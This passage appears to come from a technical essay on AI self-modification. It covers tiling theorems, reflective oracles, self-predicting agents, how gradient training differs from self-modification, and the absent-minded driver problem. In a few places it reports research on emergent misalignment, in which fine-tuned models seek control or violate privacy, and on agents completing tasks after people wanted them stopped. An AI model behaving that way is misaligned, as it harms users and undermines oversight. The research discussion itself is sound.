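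It barely meets this requirement, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge, because of an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent needn't know its later response, but its estimate of how good that response will be must be at least as high as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The assumption fails for an agent with ordinary doubts about itself. Suppose that forcing a particular response is worth 6, and that the agent thinks the response it later rates highest has an 80% chance of being worth 6 and is otherwise worth nothing. Leaving the choice open is then worth 4.8, so the agent prefers to fix its response in advance. The theorem's assumption rules out this kind of self-doubt, which is a realistic reason for self-modification.

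The restriction to one changed response is also severe. Almost any edit to a program's text changes its responses to many observations, and the edits in the previous section, such as a new tool or a new prompt, affected nearly every task. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently never finishes seeing the consequences.

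Modifications in this model are also deterministic. They always succeed and always force the same responses, whatever the agent's current policy is. The model therefore excludes edits that might introduce a bug, as well as programs that read their own text and compute a change from it, which are the programs for which self-description matters most. Finally, the proof has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. The self-referential probabilities that Christiano and others constructed in 2013 might justify this, but nobody can compute them. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, which seems right.

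### What fairness leaves out

All three theorems assume some form of fairness, meaning that an environment can respond to what an agent does but not to how it thinks. Modification-independence, in the model of Everitt and colleagues, is a similar restriction. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an environment can fairly punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Orseau and Ring's environment, which rewards every agent except one, shows why the theorems need such an assumption.

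A decision problem can be fair even if the environment reads the agent's code. Newcomb's predictor may read it, provided that the prediction depends only on which boxes the agent would take. The problem is no longer fair if others respond to the code itself. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes a program, due to Moshe Tennenholtz, that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. An agent that behaves exactly like this program but has different code gets at most 1 against it. The agent would get 2 by copying the program's text, so it has a good reason to rewrite itself without changing its behaviour.

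People can break the assumption too. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Deciding always to write 5 wouldn't help, because the person relies on the agent's reputation and would still write 9. But if the agent visibly replaced itself with a simple program that can only write 5, a sensible person would write 5, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1.

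This gap seems more serious than the restriction to one changed response, because it matters in ordinary situations. Outsiders can check a short fixed rule much more easily than they can predict a long deliberation, so an agent that needs their trust may gain by replacing the deliberation with the rule, even if both produce the same actions. Policy Fairness also rules out speed as a reason for rewriting code, since a faster program that makes the same decisions has the same effective policy.

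## Predicting one's own behaviour without paradox

The agents in the previous section know their own code through quining. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has suggested that quining may be only a stopgap, since people make decisions without access to their source code. Dai tentatively proposes treating the consequences of an option as whatever would follow if everyone with the same experiences and memories chose it. Someone replying in the same discussion pointed out that two agents could have identical memories even if hidden software makes one of them defect.

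Dai also asked how an agent could check that the code it gets from a quine is its own. Running the program doesn't check this, as the thermostat with an edited template showed, so the agent would need some way to read its code from outside.

An agent can also predict itself without using its code, for instance from what it has done before. Such predictions can be wrong for the usual reasons, but in one case every possible prediction is wrong.

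### Doing the opposite

Suppose a thermostat can either heat or wait. A display forecasts which it will do next, and the thermostat's program reads the display and does the opposite. Even a forecaster who knows everything about the thermostat can't put a correct forecast on the display. The forecaster could write the correct forecast on a piece of paper that the thermostat never reads, so the problem comes from letting the prediction influence the action.

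Forecasting a probability doesn't solve this. Suppose the display shows the probability $p$ of heating, and the thermostat heats if $p$ is below 0.5 and waits otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 makes heating certain, and any other forecast makes it impossible, so no forecast is correct. But if the thermostat heats at random with probability $1-p$, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. The second thermostat's probability of heating changes continuously with the forecast, while the first's jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5.

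### Reflective oracles

An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe one that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A question consists of a program $M$, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction $p$. It asks, roughly, whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$. For programs that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

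- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than $p$, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Now let $M$ ask the oracle about $M$ itself with $p = 0.5$ and return the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem lets $M$ include its own code in the question. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ returns 1 with probability $1-q$.

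1. If $1-q$ is greater than 0.5, the oracle has to answer 1, so $q = 1$. But then $1-q$ is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If $1-q$ is less than 0.5, the oracle has to answer 0, so $q = 0$. But then $1-q$ is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So $1-q$ is exactly 0.5. The oracle may now answer at random, and it must answer 1 half the time.

The program therefore returns 1 with probability one half, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. If $M$'s query had used 0.7 instead, the same steps would give $1-q = 0.7$, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3. The program returns the opposite of each answer, but this can't make the oracle's probabilities inconsistent with the program's behaviour.

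Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to show that one oracle can handle all programs at once. The argument starts with a guess about how the oracle answers every question. The guess determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. The oracle exists if some guess is among the answers it leads to. For the do-the-opposite program, a guess of $q$ below 0.5 leads to the answer 1 and a guess above 0.5 leads to the answer 0. At exactly 0.5, every value of $q$ is allowed, including 0.5. If the oracle could not randomise, the required answer would jump from 1 to 0 and there would be no fixed point. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers infinitely many programs and questions together.

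Christiano's earlier work on self-referential probabilities avoided the liar paradox by leaving the agent slightly unsure of its own beliefs. Here the probabilities are exact, but individual answers are unpredictable.

No program can compute such an oracle, even a program that flips coins. If one could, another program $M$ could work through the possible coin flips and calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether $M$ returns 1 with probability above 0.5. Let $M$ return 0 if this estimate is 0.5 or more, and 1 otherwise. $M$ itself flips no coins, so its output is certain. If it returns 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the estimate was at most 0.1. If it returns 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so the estimate was at least 0.9. Both cases contradict the rule that $M$ follows. A program with a real oracle can't do this, because it receives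 only the oracle's answers, not their probabilities.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles can still be approximated. These oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge on their answer probabilities, but it can't tell how close its estimates are.

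An agent can also use the oracle to choose. Fallenstein and colleagues have it build a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the utilities, between 0 and 1, that would result from actions 1 and 0. The agent asks whether this probability exceeds 0.5 and takes the action that the answer names. With utilities of 0.6 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 0, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the better action. The environment may contain other agents that choose in the same way. If they all share an oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The need to share is a heavy assumption. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify for separate agents, but more sensible for a single agent that models itself and its environment.

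### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for practical use. The method treats a statement's probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. Each day it sets new prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

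A sentence that is true exactly when its own price on a given day is below 0.5 resembles the do-the-opposite thermostat. The prices of such sentences approach 0.5 as the days pass. Each price is slightly above or below 0.5, but so close that no efficient trader can profit from the difference.

The method's self-trust property concerns beliefs on a later day $f(n)$, for instance day $2n$. Informally, for a sequence of statements $\varphi_n$ that a program can list efficiently,

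$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi_n \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

On day $n$, the method's probability for $\varphi_n$, given that its later probability for $\varphi_n$ will be above $p$, is at least about $p$. The error shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The method doesn't have to work out its later probability first. For example, suppose $\varphi_n$ is the statement that some remote digit of pi is 7. Today's probability may be 0.1, but given that tomorrow's will be above 0.95, it rises to at least about 0.95.

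An agent could use this to justify waiting for a longer calculation and then acting on the result. It gives less support to an agent about to rewrite itself. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it covers later states of the same method, not a method that someone has edited in the meantime. The exact theorem also multiplies both sides by the probability of the supposed later belief (and blurs the threshold $p$ slightly), so it puts little constraint on later beliefs that now seem very unlikely. Nor does it cover the later agent's goals, which an agent could have good reason to fear even if it trusted its successor's mathematics completely.

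### Learning a self-model from past actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, describes Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions from its past actions instead of starting with its own code. It learns to predict its environment in much the same way. Its self-model $\zeta$ is an average over a list of possible policies, weighted by how well each has predicted the agent's behaviour so far.

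Suppose the list contains a careful policy that takes the best action 90% of the time and a careless one that does so 50% of the time. If the agent gives them equal weight at first, it predicts that it will take the best action with probability 0.7. After it takes the best action five times in a row, the careful policy has about 95% of the weight, and the prediction rises to 0.88.

The agent also has a weighted average of environments, $\xi$. After history $h$, it chooses

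$$\pi_S(h) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(ha)$$

Self-AIXI compares its possible next actions on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. AIXI assumes that all its later actions will be the best available, so it has to search through entire plans. Self-AIXI improves only one action at a time, but its self-model learns from each improved action. Once the self-model predicts one step of improvement, improving on that prediction amounts to looking two steps ahead, and further rounds extend the lookahead in the same way.

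Catt and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the difference from AIXI disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\xi}^{*}(h) - V_{\xi}^{\pi_S}(h)\right] \to 0$$

Here $V_\xi^*$ is the value AIXI expects to achieve, and the average is over histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. Both values use the agent's beliefs $\xi$. For performance in the true environment to converge, those beliefs must also become accurate about what would happen under AIXI's policy. In small experiments with practical approximations, the self-predicting agent did better than the planning agent in three environments and equally well in two.

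The proof assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of environments, and that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because adding a missing policy to the list changes the self-model, which may change the actions the agent chooses. If it does, the added policy is no longer the agent's policy. A reflective oracle solves this problem. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the set of policies that programs can compute with the oracle includes a version of Self-AIXI defined over that same set.

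Another condition, called "sensible off-policy", limits how much a bad action can widen the gap between the best achievable value and the value that the self-model predicts. The expected gap after the worst next action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected gap after the action the agent actually takes, where $\gamma(1+\alpha) < 1$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $1+\alpha$ must be below about 1.11. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

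The conjecture now looks doubtful. In an example from *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. If the agent jumped in, it would swim under its decision rule. But if its self-model gives only an 80% chance of swimming, jumping has an expected value of 0.8, so the agent stays on the shore and never gets the evidence that would correct the self-model. The condition excludes such cases by requiring, in effect, that the agent already knows it would swim. Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

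### An agent that can't rely on its own actions

The swimmer would be better off trusting itself, but sometimes distrust is correct. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them, and it always plans to behave properly. Suppose working properly in such a room is worth 1, misbehaving is worth 0 and staying out is worth 0.8. AIXI expects 1 from going in, so it goes in. An agent that has learned that it misbehaves there 30% of the time expects only 0.7, so it stays out.

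Wyeth's agent predicts with a reflective oracle and uses a single model for both its actions and its percepts. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses one action at a time and predicts the rest. The corruption is represented by a function that takes the history and the action the program selected, and returns the action that really happens. If a reflective-oracle program can compute this function, and every action always has some minimum chance of happening, the agent learns to predict the effects of the corruption and its choices become nearly optimal.

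The function corrupts the robot's actions but leaves the program that learns and chooses intact. Because the function can depend on the history, it can represent lasting damage to the robot's behaviour. Predicting a fault doesn't always allow the agent to correct it. If the hardware always swaps two actions, the agent still selects the one it wants and gets the other. Wyeth defends this by arguing that a decision theory should identify which action we want if we have control.

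Wyeth also tried to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer one, by proving that an agent performs nearly optimally if it is nearly certain that it will go on following its own rule. The post now marks the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and says that the theorem is probably false as stated. It isn't easy to see how one agent could do well in both the swimmer's case and the robot's, since planning all its actions in advance would get the swimmer across but send the robot back into the radiation.

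### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hypotheses about whole "universes". Each hypothesis specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds, so the agent's actions can be evidence about its environment.

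This matters when the agent meets something similar to itself. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice with probability $c$, cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $3-2c$, so the agent cooperates if $c$ is above 0.75. It only has to believe that the two of them probably run similar programs, and it doesn't need access to the other player's code. A prior that favours simple universes makes this belief more likely, because one program used twice takes less text to describe than two different programs.

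However, Wyeth shows that with reflective oracles the separate and joint models differ less than they seem to. Each assigns every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other does, so an agent using either model can learn what the other assumes. The models differ in what the agent believes before it has much evidence.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts become accurate. To meet this requirement, they use reflective oracles and construct a new oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal model that itself consults the oracle. Like reflective oracles, the new oracle is uncomputable. They report that the off-policy condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which weight programs by their simplicity and are the natural choice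 for a universal agent. Their agents don't need the condition if they plan further and further ahead over time. But longer plans rely less on the self-model, which brings back AIXI's assumption that the agent will control its later actions.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good choices. An agent may never depart from its usual policy because it believes that doing so would be a sign of disaster, just as the agent that feared cosmic rays never took the right-hand path. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, however bad, there are beliefs that make the policy look optimal and that nothing the agent sees will contradict.

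### Foreseeing a change that has never happened

A self-modification that the agent has never tried raises the same difficulty. Suppose a thermostat has turned on the heat whenever the temperature fell below 20 degrees for 1,000 days, and is about to install an edit for the first time. One hypothesis about its policy is that it will still heat below 20 after the edit, and another is that it will heat below 18. Both predicted all 1,000 days equally well. If the first hypothesis started with four times the weight of the second, the ratio is still four to one, and another 1,000 days without an edit would not change it.

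The convergence theorems don't prevent a mistake here. In a deterministic universe, if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the agent's total surprise over its whole life is at most 10 bits. This is a strong guarantee for long stretches of ordinary behaviour, but the agent could still predict every day before the edit perfectly and then give a probability of only 1/1,024 to what it does the day after. If the edit ends the agent's existence or its ability to learn, it can't correct the error afterwards.

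A learned self-model can still predict the effects of a new modification if the modification resembles something the agent has seen. A thermostat that has observed other thermostats receive the edit, or has seen how smaller edits changed its own behaviour, has evidence that favours one hypothesis over the other. Whether that evidence applies to the new edit depends on the prior, which determines which cases count as similar.

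Source code has an advantage over experience here. A program can simulate an edited copy of its code and find out that the new version heats below 18 without ever having been that version. Quining gives an agent information that its past actions don't contain, even if it may be a stopgap as an account of how people decide. But the code of the robot in the radioactive room contains nothing about the radiation, and only experience would show that the robot misbehaves there.

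An agent could combine the two by treating its source code as one more observation. Wyeth asks what would happen if a reflective-oracle agent did this, but leaves the question open. The agent would presumably become almost certain of its later decisions, and would then have to evaluate alternatives that it considered nearly impossible. Its model gives every finite history nonzero probability, so it would never have to divide by zero, but its estimates for those alternatives might not be sensible.

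Changing the predictor itself is harder still. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the true universe depends on the agent's prior and planning method, because these determine what the agent does. An agent that edits either one therefore also changes the behaviour its self-model has to predict. Their convergence theorem assumes that the agent keeps updating its beliefs by the same rule, and they leave open how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals.

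## Training compared with self-modification

An agent that modifies itself edits its own code as one of its actions, whereas in training a separate program edits the neural network, which only supplies the outputs that the program scores.

### Where the agent ends

The thermostat that lowered its threshold after complaints changed its policy if the agent was only the network, but followed one policy throughout if the agent included the training program. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes these views by giving the agent $\lambda$ a learning rule that picks the current policy based on the history so far. On the wide view, the agent is all of $\lambda$, while on the narrow view it is only the current policy, which each update replaces with another.

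On the wide view, training modifies nothing, because $\lambda$ already contains every later change. Everitt and colleagues take this view of Q-learning. Similarly, an effective policy already contains the responses that self-modifying actions would force. The wide view lets us evaluate a learner as a whole and ask, for instance, whether later gains make up for its early mistakes.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine where learning stops and acting begins. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove that any agent in any environment can be described as switching among simpler agents, and that infinitely many sets of simpler agents would work. One such set might be all the versions of a network with different weights, with gradient descent switching among them. The same description also fits a thermostat that always heats below 20 degrees. If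 the simpler agents are "always heat" and "always wait", the thermostat switches between them whenever the temperature crosses 20. It never settles on one, so by this standard it never stops learning.

The wide view also leaves out the developers. They decide when to stop training, choose among saved versions of the network and release copies with frozen weights. If they halve the size of the updates midway, the original $\lambda$ no longer describes the run. We could widen the agent again to include the developers, but the agent would then be a company and its computers, and how companies change themselves is a different subject.

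The narrow view suits released models better. It explains why two versions from the same training run can behave differently and why a frozen copy doesn't change. However, it treats each update as something that simply happens to the network, even though the network's own actions helped produce the training data.

### One gradient step

A network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show what an update does. It reads a number $x$ and takes action 1 with probability

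$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

and action 0 otherwise. At first $w = 0$, so both actions have probability 0.5 for every $x$.

Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make rewarded actions more likely. After an action $a$ at input $x$ with reward $R$, the simplest of them changes the weight to

$$w + \eta R\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log P(a\mid x)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For action 1, the derivative is $x(1-p(x))$.

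Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the network takes action 1 at $x = 1$ and earns a reward of 1. The derivative is $1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, so $w$ becomes 0.5. The probability of action 1 changes as follows. The last column is for a lookup table that stores a separate weight for each input.

| Input $x$ | Before | After, one shared weight | After, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
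| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The network's behaviour changed more at input 2, which it had never received, than at input 1, where it earned the reward. At −1 its behaviour changed in the opposite direction. The lookup table changed only at the input it had visited. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a lookup-table policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, and an update likewise changed its behaviour only on prompts in the current batch.

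*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for how a small step on one input changes a network's output on another. For the one-weight network it reduces to

$$\Delta\log p(x') \approx \eta\,(1-p(x'))\cdot x'x\cdot(1-p(x))$$

The middle factor, $x'x$, measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights. It is 2 for the inputs 1 and 2, and −1 for the inputs 1 and −1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this factor as the similarity between inputs, measured by the network's gradients, and reports that it stays fairly stable during training.

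The formula is accurate only for small steps. At $x' = 2$ it predicts a rise of 0.5 in the logarithm, but the true rise is 0.38. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted and true rises are 0.050 and 0.049.

On the wide view, the agent in this example has not changed. It was always disposed to take action 1 at $x = 2$ with probability 0.50 if it had no history, and 0.73 after one reward for action 1 at $x = 1$. On the narrow view, a network with weight 0.5 has replaced the network with weight 0.

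### Testing the formal assumptions

The theory of self-modification is about changes an agent makes on purpose, so only the narrow view gives us something to compare with it.

| Question | Formal models | The gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change? | The agent | The training program |
| Who knows its effects? | The agent | Nobody fully, though developers can forecast some |
| How many responses change? | Exactly one in the strongest tiling theorem | All except the response to $x = 0$ |
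| Is it deterministic? | Yes | Only for given data and given weights |
| Can the agent decline? | Yes | No |

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action includes the name of the next policy, whereas the one-weight network's action is just 0 or 1. They also give looser examples of self-modification, such as a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The network resembles the rover, since an action it took led to a change it did not choose. Orseau and Ring's 2012 model, in which the environment returns the policy that will run next, is a better match for the network.

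The outside process need not follow a plan for the network either. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of a model, carry those that earn rewards into the next round and drop the rest. It summarises any such process by how often each action earns a reward in each situation, regardless of who or what judges the actions. In a test environment where a program checks only whether the agent completed its task, completing the task always earns the reward, even when people would have wanted the agent to stop.

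The step also depends on chance. The network had a 50% chance of taking action 0, and if that action earns nothing, its weight would have stayed at 0. The change in $w$ is then either 0 or 0.5, and the average change, 0.25, equals the slope of the expected reward. The size of a change also depends on the current weight. Starting from $w = 2$, the same action and reward would have added only 0.12. In the model of Demski and colleagues, by contrast, a self-modifying action forces the same responses whatever the current policy is.

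Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate what an agent can do by letting it make any modification at any time. Training is more limited. In the one-weight network, for example, the probabilities of action 1 at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ always add up to 1, so training cannot make action 1 likely at both. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent with unlimited options would not choose to harm itself, an agent with fewer options is in no greater danger. This argument doesn't apply to training, because training can change the network in ways the network didn't choose.

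The inability to decline an update matters most when the update does harm. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are equally common, action 1 is right at $x = 1$ but wrong at $x = 2$, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. Before the step, the network's average reward is 0.5. Afterwards it is right 62% of the time at $x = 1$ but only 27% at $x = 2$, so its average reward falls to 0.45. An agent with a realistic value function and a correct model of the step would refuse it. The network can't refuse, and the training program tested only $x = 1$. A gate that tested both inputs would have rejected the step. The network could have avoided the update only by taking action 0 and losing the reward.

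### What developers can foresee

A training program does what it does without a forecast, but its developers can make one. Soubki and colleagues begin with an exact account of how an update changes any measurable trait of a model's answers. Let $s$ be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, let $T$ be the average of $s$, and let $\omega$ be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Then

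$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the covariance measures how far the answers that became more likely were the ones with the trait. This is a case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For the trait "takes action 1" at $x = 2$, $\omega$ is 1.46 for action 1 and 0.54 for action 0. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.46 - 0.5 = 0.23$, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.73.

The reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a trait can spread without being rewarded itself. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test by the end of training. When 10% or 25% were correct, or there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. This is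 probably because guessing among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time, so following hints that are right half the time is rewarded more often.

The covariance can be calculated only after the update, when the new probabilities are available, so the equation explains changes but doesn't predict them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast of how common a behaviour would become, based on its frequency before reinforcement learning and how much better than average the answers showing it scored. The model's developers fitted one constant to a single run and compared the resulting predictions of reward gains with those from 318 runs. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning,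 and that this part of the update grows roughly linearly during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

These methods work best for behaviours that developers have thought to measure, and some effects of training appear on inputs very unlike the training data. One such effect is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task (training it further, usually on a small set of examples) makes it misbehave on a much wider range of prompts. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. Similarly, a reward at $x = 1$ changed the one-weight network's behaviour at $x = 2$, but a large model has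 far too many weights for anyone to tell from them which inputs training will affect.

The effect of training seems to depend heavily on what the model already contained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a few directions in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for an input) that are common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. The first gradient step already acts on these directions. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model without any fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference.

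*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning damages alignment more on some test questions than on others, and that a model's activations on those questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. Developers could use these activations to anticipate the damage, but someone would still have to choose the questions. In Everitt and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent itself knows what a change will do.

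### What a network keeps between episodes

After the gradient step, the one-weight network contains only the number 0.5. It has no record that the weight used to be 0, and it is identical to a network that started with a weight of 0.5. Detecting the change would require information from outside the weights, such as a file stating that the network once took action 1 in 50 out of 100 trials at $x = 2$. If the network now took action 1 in 73 out of 100 trials, comparing the two counts would reveal the difference. A file that described the old behaviour without a date would be misleading, like the thermostat's outdated description of itself.

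Developers can usually save the old weights, run both versions on the same inputs and go back to the old one if they prefer it.

Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation. An agent in their model that writes a note and later acts on it therefore follows the same policy throughout, and the note changes only the policy's input. By this definition, a language model that edits its own notes is not modifying itself. The coding agents that rewrite their tools and prompts modified themselves if the agent includes those files, but if the agent is the frozen model, their rewrites changed only its later observations.

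*Learning Policies with External Memory* uses the same idea to give a memoryless policy a memory. The policy receives some stored bits with each observation and can change them through its actions. With four ordinary actions and three bits, adding one action to change each bit makes 7 actions in all, while having each ordinary action also set all the bits makes $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. The first arrangement has fewer actions but may need several steps to store something. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole agent behave optimally, but its designers still have to find that policy.

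Without external memory, separate episodes are like a game with imperfect recall, in which a player forgets things it once knew. Game theorists group situations that a player can't tell apart into one information set, and the player has to follow the same rule throughout the set. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a result that splits perfect recall into three properties: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. A language model that begins each session with an empty context window can lack all three. If it receives the same prompt on Monday and Thursday, it can't tell whether it has answered that prompt before.

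The comparison holds only while the weights don't change. If they were updated between Monday and Thursday, the model would apply a different rule to the same prompt, but the standard theory requires one rule for the whole information set.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the best-known problem of this kind in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver in a bar is planning the way home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. At an exit, the driver can't tell which one it is or remember having passed one.

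A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. No fixed choice leads home, but a random one sometimes does. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected value is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

A coin toss at each exit gives 1.25. The best choice is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device for keeping track of the exits. A single bit of external memory would be enough, since a driver who marked the dashboard at the first exit would always get home and receive 4. More generally, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains, a player who knows how many actions have been played can't be absent-minded in this way, because that number distinguishes each visit from the next.

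The paradox appears when the driver reconsiders the plan on the road. A driver who follows it always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so on arriving at an exit, the driver should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If the driver uses this belief to recalculate the best $p$ for the rest of the trip, the answer is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The driver has learned nothing unexpected and still has the same preferences, but would like to change the plan. The only plan the driver would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only 1.19.

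The recalculation assumes that a change of mind at this exit will also apply at the next one. If the driver instead expects to follow the old plan at the other exit regardless of the choice made now, the conflict disappears. Exiting is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, which also gives $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. The driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found both arguments plausible and did not choose between them. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox.

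For neural networks, the answer depends on who is deciding. A frozen network that happens to take an unusual action in one session doesn't thereby change what it will do in another, so the other visit should be held fixed. A training program that changes the weights changes the behaviour at both visits together, so it is in the position of the driver in the bar. Most of the planning has then been done before the network reaches the road. (A language model that reasons at length before it answers does some of its own planning there, and the driver's puzzle could arise for it.)

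### Training a forgetful agent

Gradient steps can find the driver's best plan without reasoning about which exit the driver has reached. The slope of $V$ is $4 - 6p$. If $p$ starts at 0.5 and each step adds a tenth of the slope, $p$ goes to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, and approaches 2/3.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a general version of this connection in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. They consider strategies that the player can't improve on with a single deviation, assuming it will follow the strategy at every other visit. They call these causal decision theory equilibria because the player treats its other choices as fixed. The value of a single deviation is a partial derivative of the player's expected utility, so the equilibria are exactly the points where gradient methods can stop because no small change would bring an immediate improvement.

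Such a point may be far from the best one. Take the red and green buttons again, and this time let nobody tell the agent which of its two presses it is making. If it presses green with probability $g$ each time, its expected payoff in dollars is

$$10g^2 + 5(1-g)^2$$

and the slope is $30g - 10$. Training that starts at $g = 0.4$ leads to green both times and $10. Training that starts at 0.3 leads to red both times and $5, because a slightly higher chance of green makes the payoff worse there. An updateless agent that compared the two pure choices would press green wherever training had started.

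Tewolde and colleagues explain that finding the best strategy amounts to maximising a polynomial and is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a class of these games that can be solved efficiently and is wider than the classes known before.

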